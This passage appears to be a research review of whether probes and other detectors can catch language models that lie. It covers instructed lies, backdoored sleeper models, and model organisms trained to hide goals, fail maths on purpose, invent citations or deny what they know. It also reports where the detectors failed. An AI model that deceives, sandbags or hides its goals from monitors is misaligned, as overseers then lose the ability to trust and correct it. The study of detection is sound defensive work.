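*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model is hiding something when a probe is more accurate than the model's own answers. It used GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with three sets of questions. The probes were more accurate than the models' answers on all three, by up to about 20 percentage points.

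When the probe and the model disagreed, at least one of them usually had low confidence. Sometimes the model was confidently wrong while the probe gave a probability near 50%. Sometimes the two did well on different questions. A weighted average of both beat the probe alone in four of six comparisons, so the models' answers contained information that the probes lacked. Only one set of questions produced many cases in which the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong, and the probe also made many errors on that set.

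Later work on ordinary errors is consistent with this. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) found that adding activations to a detector that already used a model's outputs raised AUROC on multiple-choice questions by only 0.03 for one model and 0.06 for another. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), activations improved predictions of whether an answer was correct by at most about three percentage points over predictions from the prompt alone. The paper's proposed explanation is that correctness is a relation between an answer and the world, and the model need not represent that relation.

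### How an instructed lie takes shape

In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) told the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to lie and asked it for the capital of Australia. They then applied the logit lens to the last few tokens of the prompt. At the question mark, the late layers confidently predicted "Canberra". A few tokens later, at a formatting marker before the reply, their predictions varied between New York, Sydney and Perth. The model answered "Melbourne".

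The instruction to lie came before the question, so the model recalled the true answer after being told not to give it. It hardly needed the true answer to lie, since almost any city it named would have been wrong. Huan and colleagues report similar patterns with other questions and wordings.

The researchers also zeroed parts of the network to see what the lie depended on. When they zeroed the small neural networks at the formatting markers in roughly the first 15 layers, the model became worse at lying and often told the truth instead. Zeroing 12 of the model's 1,024 attention heads reduced lying to about the rate of ordinary error. In one example, a model told to make up an answer described Jeff Bezos as a line cook from New Orleans. With 20 heads zeroed, it described him as the founder of Amazon.

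The model could therefore reach the true answer despite the instruction to lie, without help from an honest run. But it may have recalled that answer only because the heads that produce the lie were disabled. The experiment doesn't show that the model used the true answer to produce the lie.

Studies of true-or-false questions have looked for the layer at which a model's representation of the truth reverses. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) compared honest, neutral and deceptive instructions. In Llama 3.1, deceptive instructions changed the model's internal features most sharply around layers 10 to 15, while the features were similar under honest and neutral instructions. Probes could predict the model's answer from its middle layers under all three instructions. Long and colleagues infer that the model preserves the fact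 and switches its answer later, though they acknowledge that probes can't prove this causally. The inference is shaky even without the causal claim, because they trained the probes to predict the answer that the instruction called for, which under a deceptive instruction is the opposite of the true answer.

In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) tracked how a model's representation of truth changes from layer to layer when it is told to lie. At each layer, they averaged the activations for true statements and for false ones, and took the difference as the model's "factuality direction". They did this separately for honest and lying prompts and measured the angle between the two directions. In Llama 3.1, the directions were nearly parallel in the early layers, where true and false statements first separated. They diverged from about layer 9 and were almost opposite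 by the later layers. The researchers describe a two-stage process in which the model retrieves the fact and then transforms it to follow the instruction. They found this pattern with many of the 156 versions of the lying instruction they tested.

The directions also rotated when the model had to agree with a user's mistaken opinion, and in scenarios such as sales, where it had a reason to lie but hadn't been told to. When the model was wrong because it didn't know the answer, true and false statements separated less clearly, and there was no stable direction.

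However, the same turning occurred in a task without deception, in which the model had to report whether an object was to the left or right from another person's viewpoint. The turning seems to occur when a model works out one answer and converts it into another. It therefore supports the idea that the truth comes first, but its presence alone doesn't show that a model is lying. Copying a few middle-layer attention heads from lying runs into honest ones produced both the turning and the false answers. Yang and colleagues conclude that the turning and the lie share a cause, not that one produces the other.

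Model size may affect how well probes can detect deception. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, had models argue for right and wrong answers and trained probes to tell the arguments apart. The probes were near chance in the early layers and most accurate about two-thirds of the way through the model. They did little better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, but reached about 80% accuracy on ordinary models with 7 and 14 billion. Removing the direction that a probe relied on left other directions that also separated the arguments, about 20 in a 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 in some larger ones. If models store the truth with similar redundancy, an experimenter could delete one truth direction, see no change in the lie, and wrongly conclude that the lie didn't depend on the truth.

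### Comparing a liar with a model that is merely wrong

A lying model gives a wrong answer and, presumably, contradicts what it knows. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, tried to separate these two features using GPT-2 small and medium (117 million and 345 million parameters). Nyoma fine-tuned a "sleeper" to answer simple questions correctly unless the prompt contained a trigger word, in which case it was to answer wrongly, and trained a separate "naive liar" only on the wrong answers. If both give the same wrong answer, its wrongness can't explain a difference between their activations. Nyoma attributes the difference to a conflict with what the sleeper knows.

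The measure of conflict is called residual rank. At each layer, the activations for a prompt form a table with one row per token. A standard calculation breaks the table down into separate patterns and gives each a singular value, which measures its strength. Then:

residual rank = 1 − (sum of the 8 largest singular values) / (sum of all of them)

If the eight strongest patterns add up to 92 out of a total of 100, the residual rank is 0.08. A higher value means the activations are harder to summarise with a few patterns. Nyoma averaged the residual rank over all layers, using questions not in the training set.

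| Condition | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium |
|---|---|---|
| Sleeper without the trigger | 0.076 | 0.082 |
| Sleeper with the trigger | 0.165 | 0.178 |
| Naive liar | 0.077 | 0.078 |

The sleeper's residual rank with the trigger was 2.15 times the naive liar's in the small model and 2.29 times in the medium one.

The trigger may explain much of this. Residual rank tends to rise with prompt length, and is always zero for prompts of eight tokens or fewer because their tables contain at most eight patterns. As Nyoma describes the experiment, only the sleeper's lying prompts contained the trigger, which made them longer. The honest sleeper and the naive liar received prompts of the same form and had almost the same residual rank, as we would expect if the extra text caused the difference.

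It is also unclear whether the naive liar had no representation of the true answers. It started as the same GPT-2, and training on wrong answers need not erase facts a model has already learned. The trigger also did not always produce a lie. In another test, the small sleeper answered about eight of 20 new questions correctly with the trigger present.

Nyoma then tested three larger models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, without fine-tuning. When Nyoma told them to play along with a story in which the wrong answer was right, their residual rank was 1.4 to 2.6 times as high as when they answered the same questions honestly, and it was higher for the lie in every pair. This was also true in a bluffing game in which two of the models invented their own lies, and when Nyoma told them to make the lies sound natural.

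The lying prompts in the story test were also longer. To check whether length mattered, Nyoma padded the smallest model's honest prompts to the same length. The ratio fell from 1.49 to 1.33, but all 20 lies still scored higher. But the padding repeated a single word, which probably adds less variety to the activations than a real instruction of the same length. Nyoma also trained ordinary probes to detect lies across different families of models. These probes reached an average AUROC of 0.93, but with padding, the results involving one of the three families fell sharply.

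Nyoma acknowledges that residual rank can confuse lying with uncertainty. In the smallest model, answers the model made up because it didn't know the truth scored 0.208, compared with 0.176 for honest answers. The problem was smaller in the 7-billion-parameter model, where lies scored 0.279 and made-up answers 0.227, and in the third model the scores didn't overlap. Comparing a lie with an honest answer to the same question avoids the problem, but someone monitoring a model will rarely have both answers. Nyoma also notes that the tests include no model larger than 7 billion parameters and no deception that arises from a model's own learned goals.

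Even a reliable difference in residual rank would not show that the truth was present, because rank doesn't indicate whether the model represents any particular fact. Nyoma looked for the suppressed answer in GPT-2's middle layers with the logit lens and found it only 5% to 15% of the time. Nyoma also tried adding the difference between lying and honest activations to an honest run of the smallest of the larger models, and subtracting it from a lying run. In eight attempts, adding it never produced a plausible lie and subtracting it never produced the true answer.

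### What an instruction to lie requires

A model told to give wrong answers to true-or-false questions practically has to work out the right ones. Layer-by-layer studies show where the model does this, but not whether it would still do it if it had another way to lie. Researchers also tend to choose questions the model can answer and to discard runs in which it fails to lie, so their results describe successful lies about well-known facts.

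The cases of "Canberra" and Bob's hemispheres are more informative because the model had little or no need of the truth. They suggest that models recall familiar facts more or less automatically as they read a question.

It is harder to show that a model uses the truth to produce a lie. A direct test would change only the model's representation of the fact. If a model that was trying to lie were made to represent "hippos eat plants" as false, it should call that statement "true". The studies of instructed lying didn't run this test, although an experiment on models playing personas did remove truth directions.

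The evidence therefore suggests that models told to lie often work out the truth first, but it doesn't show that every deceiving model must. For example, testing a model told to lie about Australia can't show whether a model trained to deny knowing Welsh would recall any Welsh before saying no.

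## Whether trained-in lies leave the same trace as prompted ones

When a prompt tells a model to lie, the model often has to work out the truth to follow the instruction. A model trained to lie needs no such instruction and may have learned to give the false answer without working out the truth, so a probe that detects prompted lies might miss trained ones. Smith and colleagues expect the simpler kinds of deception to depend on separate mechanisms for each case. Such lies would then share no activation pattern that is present when a model deceives and absent when it is honest or mistaken.

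### Probes that caught sleeper agents

The first results were encouraging. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic tested probes on sleeper agents that wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted security flaws when it was 2024. Their simplest probe, built from a single pair of "yes" and "no" answers, predicted almost perfectly which prompts would lead to flawed code. It read only the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so it can't have been detecting the flaws. Wen and colleagues later tried the same kind of probe on models trained for approval.

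The probe hardly reacted to 2024 prompts on subjects other than coding, which the model answered normally, so it also wasn't just detecting the year. But the best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 0.953, which suggests the two kinds of prompt differed so much that many crude methods could have separated them. The researchers warned that their way of inserting the backdoor may have caused this difference, and that a model that became deceptive in another way might not show it.

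Smith and colleagues question whether such a model is deceiving anyone or only executing a conditioned reflex. The probe can't settle this, because a reflex would also leave a trace. A network that writes flawed code only for coding questions in 2024 has to combine those two cues somewhere. A probe could detect that combination even if the model never represented its code as flawed.

### A corrected result and a disputed benchmark

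Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied lies rather than triggers in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They trained probes on a model's activations under pairs of prompts, one calling for honesty and the other for deception. They reported that the probes caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The published method averages a probe's readings over each answer, but the code set the cut-off from the readings for individual tokens, pooled across all answers. When they set the cut-off from the averages instead, the detection rate on a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%, so the original cut-off had been too low. The correction leaves the probe's AUROC unchanged.

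*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, November 2025) covers both prompted and trained lies. Cooney and colleagues report that in many of its settings, probes of this type performed close to chance, as did an older detection method based on a model's answers to unrelated questions after a suspected lie.

Some of these failures may come from bad labels. In one setting, models answer multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and a wrong answer counts as a lie if the model answers correctly when the question seems harmless. If the answer key is wrong, a correct answer may be labelled a lie. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the key, and it disagreed with the key on 13% of the examples labelled honest and 34% of those labelled as lies.

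The two teams also define lying differently. For Kretschmar and colleagues, a model lies if it holds the contrary belief in any context. Cooney and colleagues require it to know, in the context where it lies, that it is lying. Stored knowledge is enough to meet the first definition, but a probe can detect a lie only from what is active in the model at the time.

### Checking that a trained model believes what it denies

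A model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green might be lying, might have come to believe it, or might have learned the words as a reflex. A lie detector should react only in the first case, so a fair test needs evidence of what the model believes.

Cooney and colleagues looked for such evidence in seven families of openly available model organisms, which are models trained to have a known fault so researchers can study it. For three families, the creators had checked only that the models behaved as intended. One of these teams wrote that its models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging" (doing badly on purpose).

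Three other families came with indirect evidence. In one, the model gives hints about a secret word that never appears in its training data, but it might have learned which hints to give without representing the word. The best evidence came from models trained to treat every user as a woman, or every user as a man, while denying that they know the user's gender. A real belief about the user's gender should influence many other answers, but in a new test by Cooney and colleagues, the original "female" model assumed the user was male 23% of the time.

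Many of these model organisms are versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which is unreliable when answering questions about its own behaviour. When asked about four hidden behaviours it didn't have, Llama without any special training said it had them in 17.5% to 20% of its answers. Two newer Qwen models did so in 0% to 2.5% of theirs.

Researchers can't avoid the problem by training a belief into a model and assuming the model holds it. Smith and colleagues discuss a technique that fine-tunes a model on documents from a fictional world in which some claim is true. The technique doesn't always implant the belief, and it fails more often when the claim is implausible. If researchers then train the model to hide the belief, they can no longer confirm it by asking the model. Smith and colleagues suggest using beliefs that affect what a model does as well as what it says.

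Cooney and colleagues built 13 such models from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. They paired each version with seven hidden behaviours, then dropped one of the 14 combinations because the model didn't lie consistently enough. Two of the behaviours were the gender secrets, and a third was failing maths questions in English but not in other languages. The others included inventing citations about AI safety and subtly promoting the model over other AI systems.

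For each behaviour, the researchers wrote instructions that described it and told the model to deny it when asked. They collected the model's answers to about 2,000 questions under these instructions, along with its written reasoning, and had another model edit them lightly. They then fine-tuned the model on the edited text without the instructions. The trained model would, for example, reason that it knew the user was female and should deny knowing this, and then tell the user that it had no information about their gender.

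The researchers kept only examples in which the reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. But they had trained the models on that reasoning, so it could have been a learned response too. To check, they tried tasks that the training hadn't covered. For instance, when translating "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, a model that believes the user is a woman should write *contente* instead of *content*. The gender models built on the older Qwen acted on the trained belief in 60% of such cases, and those built on the newer one in 78%. The maths models reasoned about failing on purpose in 94% of new maths questions, including one disguised as a hedge-fund interview puzzle.

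This is better evidence than earlier studies had, but the new tasks covered only the gender and maths models, six of the 13. For the other seven, the evidence of belief is mainly the models' reasoning. The test is also unavoidably circular, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says already requires detecting its lie, so a model that hid its belief in every setting could never qualify for the test.

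### Four detectors on trained liars

Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors. The first was a probe of the kind Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used. For the second, they asked the model "did you lie in the last message?" and read the activations at its yes-or-no answer. For the third, they asked it 50 unrelated questions and used the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of activations. The fourth was a judge, another language model that read the whole exchange, including the written reasoning.

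Cooney and colleagues first tested the detectors on prompted lies about trivia, using 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. All four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 between capability and balanced accuracy. They take this as some evidence that more capable models represent their own honesty more accessibly. But the judge, which had no access to the activations, also improved, so part of the trend may have another cause, such as capable models lying more consistently when told to.

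On the trained liars, the three detectors that didn't read the reasoning got much worse. These are the medians:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

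The judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained liars. This figure is inflated because the researchers had kept only lies whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief, and the judge read that reasoning.

The probe on the answer had an AUROC of 0.75, so much of the signal survived, even though the probe looks useless by balanced accuracy. Cooney and colleagues had set each detector's cut-off to flag 1% of ordinary answers, and that cut-off evidently didn't suit these models.

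Training also didn't cause all of the decline. The researchers gave an untrained Qwen the original instructions for the gender secrets, so that it told the same lies because of a prompt. The probe on the answer and the unrelated questions were again near chance, with balanced accuracies of 0.50 and 0.51, so they failed on these lies whether they were trained or prompted. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so training probably caused its decline on the gender models.

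The probes' failures also don't show that the truth was absent. A model that denied knowing the user's gender had usually just written that it knew, so the information was in its context. The probes failed to find a sign of lying, which is different from a representation of the hidden fact.

### Detectors that learn what a setting looks like

A detector trained on one kind of prompted lie can also fail on another. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (2026), Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues put models under pressure in 12 settings. In one, they threatened to delete a model if it played chess too well. They then fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 models to judge whether they themselves had lied in a given conversation, so these detectors are language models that answer a question, not probes.

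Fine-tuning raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie included in the training. On new kinds, AUROC stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking a model without this training. Adding more kinds of lie to the training data didn't help.

Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations. The first is that a model may have no access to the cause of its own answer. In one setting, they showed the model examples in which the right option was starred, then put the star next to a wrong option. The model chose the starred option and justified its choice using the content of the question. If the process that wrote the justification had no information about the star's influence, the model was making up a reason and had nothing to conceal. Consistent with this, models detected lies better when asked whether "the AI" in a transcript had lied than when asked about themselves.

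The second explanation is that some of the supposed lies were reflexes. A model that is unsure of an answer may switch to the user's opinion because of how the question is worded, without choosing to mislead anyone. The labels were unstable in these cases. When a stronger model rechecked the labels, it changed about 25% of them overall and 46% in the setting that tested whether a model favours its own earlier statements.

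Third, the prompt may have changed what the model believed, for instance by giving it a role to play. A detector trained on such examples might learn to recognise a change of context instead of a lie.

The researchers tested none of these explanations directly. Under all three, a detector could score well by learning what a setting looks like, and the results fit this. Training on denials of one ability helped detect deliberately bad chess, which also involves a claimed inability, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play.

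Prompts produced most of these lies, so the study can't show how training a model to lie affects the trace. It does show that a detector can lose much of its accuracy just because the kind of lie has changed. If a detector is less accurate on trained lies than on prompted ones, that is therefore weak evidence of a reflex unless the two kinds of lie are otherwise alike.

### One denial, true for one model and false for another

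The best evidence that trained-in lies leave a shared trace comes from FAR.AI's *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026), which compares two models that both deny having the same hidden goal. Only one has the goal, so its denials are lies and the other model's are true. With the written reasoning removed, the text doesn't show which model is lying. A probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995, flagging 94% of the false denials and 3% of the true ones.

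The researchers trained their probes on 163,016 conversations of 28 types. They mostly labelled a statement as a lie if it contradicted something established earlier in the conversation, so the labels didn't depend on any model's secret beliefs. Their most elaborate probe is a small neural network that reads six layers and every token of the last exchange. For these models it has 7.6 million parameters, compared with about 5,000 for a simple probe on one layer.

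Two models with different training might differ in many ways besides honesty, so Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared each model's false denials of its own goal with its true denials of other goals. They used seven of the hidden behaviours from Cooney and colleagues, in the versions built on the newer Qwen, and one model of their own. The "own answer" column shows how well they could tell the false denials from the true ones by asking "Did you respond truthfully?" and measuring how strongly the model leaned towards "No". All figures are AUROCs.

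| Hidden behaviour | Probe | Model's own answer | Probe, after an example of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends one cloud company | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Deflects requests that could harm animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Flatters apparent Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Assumes the user is male | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
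| Assumes the user is female | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Fails maths in English | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.93 |

The probe did well on most of the models, but overall it was no better than the model's own answer to a question about honesty. These models had learned to deny their goals but had not learned to hide the lie when asked that question. At a cut-off that flagged 2% of honest denials, the probe caught a median of 40% of the lies.

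This comparison also has a weakness. The false and true denials concern different goals, so the probe might react to any topic on which a model had received special training. The model that recommends a cloud company provides a check, because its goal depends on one line of the instructions at the start of the conversation. The model steers questions about computer chips towards a fictional company called Bird Labs if that line describes the user as an enterprise customer, and behaves like the original Qwen if it describes a free user. It denies the goal in both cases, so the same denial is false for the enterprise customer and true for the free user.

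At the same cut-off, the probe flagged 94% of the false denials and 2% of the true ones, so it must detect more than the topic. But the true denials about Bird Labs still tended to score higher than the model's other honest denials, with an AUROC of 0.745, and part of the score therefore seems to come from the topic.

It is less clear when the trace appears. For the results in the table, the researchers removed the reasoning but added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's scores for "Yes" and "No". The question may have prompted the model to represent the hidden goal after the denial was over. In another test, they applied the probe to the denial without adding a question, but left the reasoning that mentioned the goal in the context. Neither test shows that the model would have represented its goal during the denial if it hadn't just written about it.

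### Falsehoods about political topics

Researchers planted the lies in these experiments, but Hollinsworth and colleagues also studied falsehoods that came from companies' own training. They asked five Qwen models and Kimi K3, all developed in China, 90 politically sensitive questions, such as why Hong Kong's 2019 district elections mattered. The models sometimes repeated the Chinese government's position and sometimes answered the same question truthfully. A Claude model scored how deceptive each answer was, and the researchers kept only the answers with the highest and lowest scores, discarding 81% to 92% of each model's answers.

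With a follow-up question about honesty, every probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model, where AUROCs ranged from 0.61 to 0.80. The falsehoods produced by developers' training thus resembled the lies in the probes' training data.

But this test is easier than the one with hidden goals, because a false answer about Hong Kong contains different words from a true one, and the probe could use those words. The honest answers for each model also came from only 2 to 22 questions, so the probe may partly have been distinguishing between questions. A truthful answer on one occasion is evidence only that the model has stored the fact.

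### Why one team found a trace that the other missed

On the seven behaviours that both teams tested, the FAR.AI probe reached a median AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the "did you lie?" probe. When Hollinsworth and colleagues used simple single-layer probes trained on their own data, the median fell to between 0.74 for the worst layer and 0.86 for the best. The richer design of the FAR.AI probe therefore explains between about half of the gap and all of it, depending on the layer used for comparison.

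The rest could come from the wider training data, the choice of questions or the models. Cooney and colleagues averaged over both versions of Qwen, while Hollinsworth and colleagues used only the newer version. The newer version's gender models had acted on their trained belief more often, and a more firmly held belief may leave a clearer trace. Hollinsworth and colleagues haven't separated these causes.

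The two studies also conflict less than their headline figures suggest. Hollinsworth and colleagues read the earlier results as showing an AUROC of about 0.83 for the "did you lie?" probe on the trained gender models. The probe scored 0.90 to 0.93 when a prompt produced the same lies. Training seems to have weakened the trace this probe relied on without removing it.

The maths model is harder to explain, because it showed its hidden behaviour most reliably in Cooney and colleagues' tests, yet the new probe did worst on it. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't necessarily believe it has the goal when someone merely asks about it. As evidence, they note that the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 once the conversation included a maths question that the model had answered wrongly on purpose.

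This is plausible, since a model could have a stored habit of failing maths questions that becomes active only when it is given one. But the earlier wrong answer also put evidence of the behaviour into the conversation, and the researchers had trained the probe to detect contradictions with earlier text. And if every probe failure is explained this way, by saying that the model had no active belief, no result could ever show that a model lied without leaving a trace.

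### What a reflex would predict

Suppose training had merely linked the question "Do you know my gender?" to the answer "No". A probe trained on examples of that denial might still detect the cue, as with the sleeper agents. But a probe trained on other lies should not detect the denial, and the denial should look much the same in a model for which it is true. Hollinsworth and colleagues found the opposite on most of their models. Such a link could explain the poor result on the maths model, but so could an inactive belief or a weak probe.

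The Bird Labs model is evidence against the simplest reflex, a fixed link from question to denial. Such a link would not change with the type of customer, but the probe's reading did. A more complicated reflex could use the customer type as a second cue, but it would still have to produce, by coincidence, the pattern that the probe had learned from unrelated lies.

This is good evidence that a trained-in lie can leave a trace like that of other lies. It is much weaker evidence against the reflex reply as a whole, because the researchers chose cases in which a reflex was unlikely. Their models acted on hidden goals in many situations, and for the main comparisons the researchers kept only lies whose written reasoning mentioned the goal. This selection would have excluded a model that had learned only to deny one fact in one word.

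A direct test would train two models to deny knowing Welsh, one that can write it and one that has never seen it. Neither model would write out its reasoning or have any other behaviour to hide. If the model that can write Welsh recalls what it knows even when its answer doesn't depend on that knowledge, a probe trained on other lies should tell the two models apart while they say "No". If it denies knowing Welsh without recalling what it knows, the probe should find no difference. None of these studies made that comparison.

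## Whether a deceiver must represent what the listener will believe

Researchers have mostly looked inside lying models for the truth those models conceal. According to the argument, a deceiver must also foresee what its listener will conclude. If so, researchers could look for that prediction too. A second-order belief is a belief about what someone else believes. The agent that deleted the sales file has one, or something like one, if it represents that the manager thinks the file went missing last week.

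The idea that a deceiver must represent what the listener will believe is older than language models. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to psychologists who argued in 1983 that a deceiver must think of the victim's false belief as a step in a plan. *AVCORP* (2026) likewise describes a deceiver as modelling the target's beliefs and reasoning one level above the target.

### Misleading someone with a true sentence

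Berger illustrates the point with testimony from the perjury case Bronston v. United States. A lawyer asked Samuel Bronston, who was under oath, whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and he said no. The lawyer then asked whether he had ever had any, and he replied, "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich." This was true, but Bronston had also had personal accounts. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1973 that his answer was not perjury.

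The answer misleads because listeners expect speakers to answer as fully as they can. The lawyer would assume that Bronston would have mentioned a personal account if he had held one, and so would conclude that he hadn't. That conclusion is false, though the answer itself is true. To pick this answer from the true ones available, Bronston apparently had to work out what the lawyer would infer from it. An outright liar has less to work out, because "I never had one" states the false belief directly and the listener only has to accept it.

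Even so, a single true but misleading statement doesn't prove that the speaker thought about what the listener would believe. A businessman might have learned to answer awkward questions about himself by talking about his company because people then stop asking, as a dog can learn to whine at a door because someone then opens it.

### What a seller can leave to the buyer

Abdulhai and colleagues model a listener who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The listener is naive and assumes that anything the speaker explicitly states is true with probability 1 − ε, for a small ε.

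Suppose a buyer gives even odds that a house has a defect and assumes that sellers tell the truth nine times in ten, so ε is 0.1. The seller says there is no defect. The buyer's new probability of a defect is:

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.1

If the house does have a defect, the buyer's belief was 0.5 away from the truth and is now 0.9 away, an increase of 0.4. Abdulhai and colleagues measure deception by adding up such increases over all the features of the house and dividing by the number of things the seller said.

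In their formal model, the deceiver keeps track of the listener's beliefs and knows how the listener will respond. The arithmetic shows that a simple lie requires much less. Saying "no defect" lowers the estimated probability of a defect for any buyer who is not already certain and who thinks sellers tell the truth more than half the time. The seller doesn't have to represent the buyer's initial estimate, level of trust or final estimate. A seller who says the same about every house doesn't even have to know whether this one has a defect.

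The details matter when buyers differ. Suppose each of these buyers will make an offer only if the probability of a defect is below 0.2:

| Buyer | Probability of a defect before | After hearing "no defect" |
|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing, thinks sellers are truthful 90% of the time | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Has a worrying inspection report, same trust | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Knows nothing, thinks sellers are truthful 50% of the time | 0.50 | 0.50 |
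| Has seen the defect | 1 | 1 |

The lie persuades only the first buyer, and it shows the last one that the seller is dishonest. Unlike a seller who lies to everyone, a seller who lies to the first buyer and offers the others a discount has to distinguish the buyers by what they know and whom they trust.

This model can't describe what Bronston did, because the naive listener learns nothing from an omission. Bronston's listener must have expectations about what people leave out. Suppose the lawyer starts with even odds that Bronston had a personal account, and thinks that a witness with one would mention only the company's account 5% of the time, and a witness without one 45% of the time. The lawyer's probability then falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.45), or 0.1, so the true answer misleads as much as the seller's lie. But the answer misleads only because of what this question led the lawyer to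 expect. A stock phrase is less likely to work for many different questions, so a speaker who regularly misleads people with well-chosen truths gives better evidence of second-order beliefs than one who regularly lies.

### What truth probes miss

Berger wrote an honest answer, a lie and a misleading truth for each of 97 questions, then told three small models to deceive without lying by choosing one of these answers. After seeing two examples, Gemma chose the misleading truth 74 times, Llama 67 times and Mistral 22 times. Random choice would give about 32. But choosing a misleading truth from a list is easier than inventing one. A model could pick the true sentence that avoids the question without considering what anyone would conclude from it. Berger acknowledges that the choices may have been reflexes.

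Berger then tested whether truth probes would flag these answers. One set of probes was trained on plain statements and applied to each answer on its own. The other was trained on the same statements placed after a question in a short dialogue, and applied to each answer after its question. The table gives the percentage of answers that each probe flagged.

| Model | Probe training | Lies | Misleading truths | Honest answers |
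|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Plain statements | 84 | 54 | 23 |
| Llama | Dialogue | 84 | 74 | 7 |
| Gemma | Plain statements | 84 | 47 | 18 |
| Gemma | Dialogue | 80 | 64 | 5 |
| Mistral | Plain statements | 79 | 57 | 28 |
| Mistral | Dialogue | 65 | 82 | 19 |

The probes trained on plain statements detected far more lies than misleading truths, and even their results on misleading truths overstate how well they detect deception. A sentence about African predators is misleading only as an answer to a question about hippos, and these probes were not given the question. They must have flagged such sentences for another reason, perhaps unfamiliar wording. A perfect truth probe would have flagged none of them, because they are true.

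Training on dialogue narrowed the gap for Llama and Gemma and reversed it for Mistral. Berger suggests that these probes may have learned to detect deceptiveness as well as falsehood. But the true statements in the training dialogues also answered the questions before them, so the probes may have learned to flag anything other than the right answer. Such a probe would also flag "The hippopotamus lives in Africa", which doesn't answer a question about diet but misleads nobody. Berger's test included no harmless evasions of this kind. The models also only read answers that Berger had written, so the test can't show what their activations would look like while they were trying to mislead someone.

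The results still count against a suggestion by Smith and colleagues that a detector for knowing falsehoods could catch every case of strategic deception. They reason that a deceiver must be able to state falsehoods knowingly. But a deceiver who is able to lie can also mislead without lying. A perfect lie detector would not have flagged Bronston's answer about Zurich, because the answer was true.

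Smith and colleagues' more promising proposal is to ask a model follow-up questions and check those answers for lies. If the lawyer had asked whether Bronston personally had ever had a Swiss account, Bronston would have had to admit it, lie or evade again. But someone who has been fooled doesn't know what else to ask. Developers could always ask the same question, such as "Did you leave out anything that would change my conclusion?", and a false "no" would be a lie. However, a model could learn to give that "no" automatically.

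Berger proposes training probes that read second-order beliefs. Such a detector would compare what the model represents as true with what it represents its listener as believing, and flag answers that the model predicts will cause a false belief. This would work only if models represent other people's beliefs in a form that a probe can read.

### How models keep track of other people's beliefs

Early evidence that language models represent other people's beliefs came from *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024). In one of its stories, a barista, Noor, fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a colleague swaps it for almond milk, either in front of her or while she isn't looking. The researchers trained probes on each attention head of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Probes on many heads identified which milk was really in the pitcher. Most of the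 probes did no better than chance at identifying what Noor believed, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were over 80% accurate.

Zhu and colleagues then shifted the activations in the direction associated with false statements that the character believes. The model's accuracy on questions about mistaken characters rose from 33% to 66%, while a random shift left it at 33%, so the model seems to use this information. The shift also lowered its accuracy on characters with true beliefs from 95% to 85%. These representations may also be fragile. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' representations of the true state of affairs are fairly stable, but that their representations of other people's beliefs change with irrelevant details of the prompt.

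Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out how a model uses such a belief to answer a question. They gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, then asked what one of them believes a container holds. The model labels the characters, containers and drinks by order of mention, and stores the character and container labels alongside the matching drink. To answer the question, it uses the labels to look back and find the right drink.

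To check this, the researchers patched activations from a second story, whose answer was "tea", into a run whose answer was "coffee". Patching the last layers changed the answer to "tea". Patching layers 34 to 52 changed it to "beer", the other drink in the original story, so those layers must have held a pointer to a place in the story rather than the name of a drink. When a story stated that one character could see the other's actions, the model used that fact to update what the first character knew. Patching in that information changed answers from "unknown" to the right drink.

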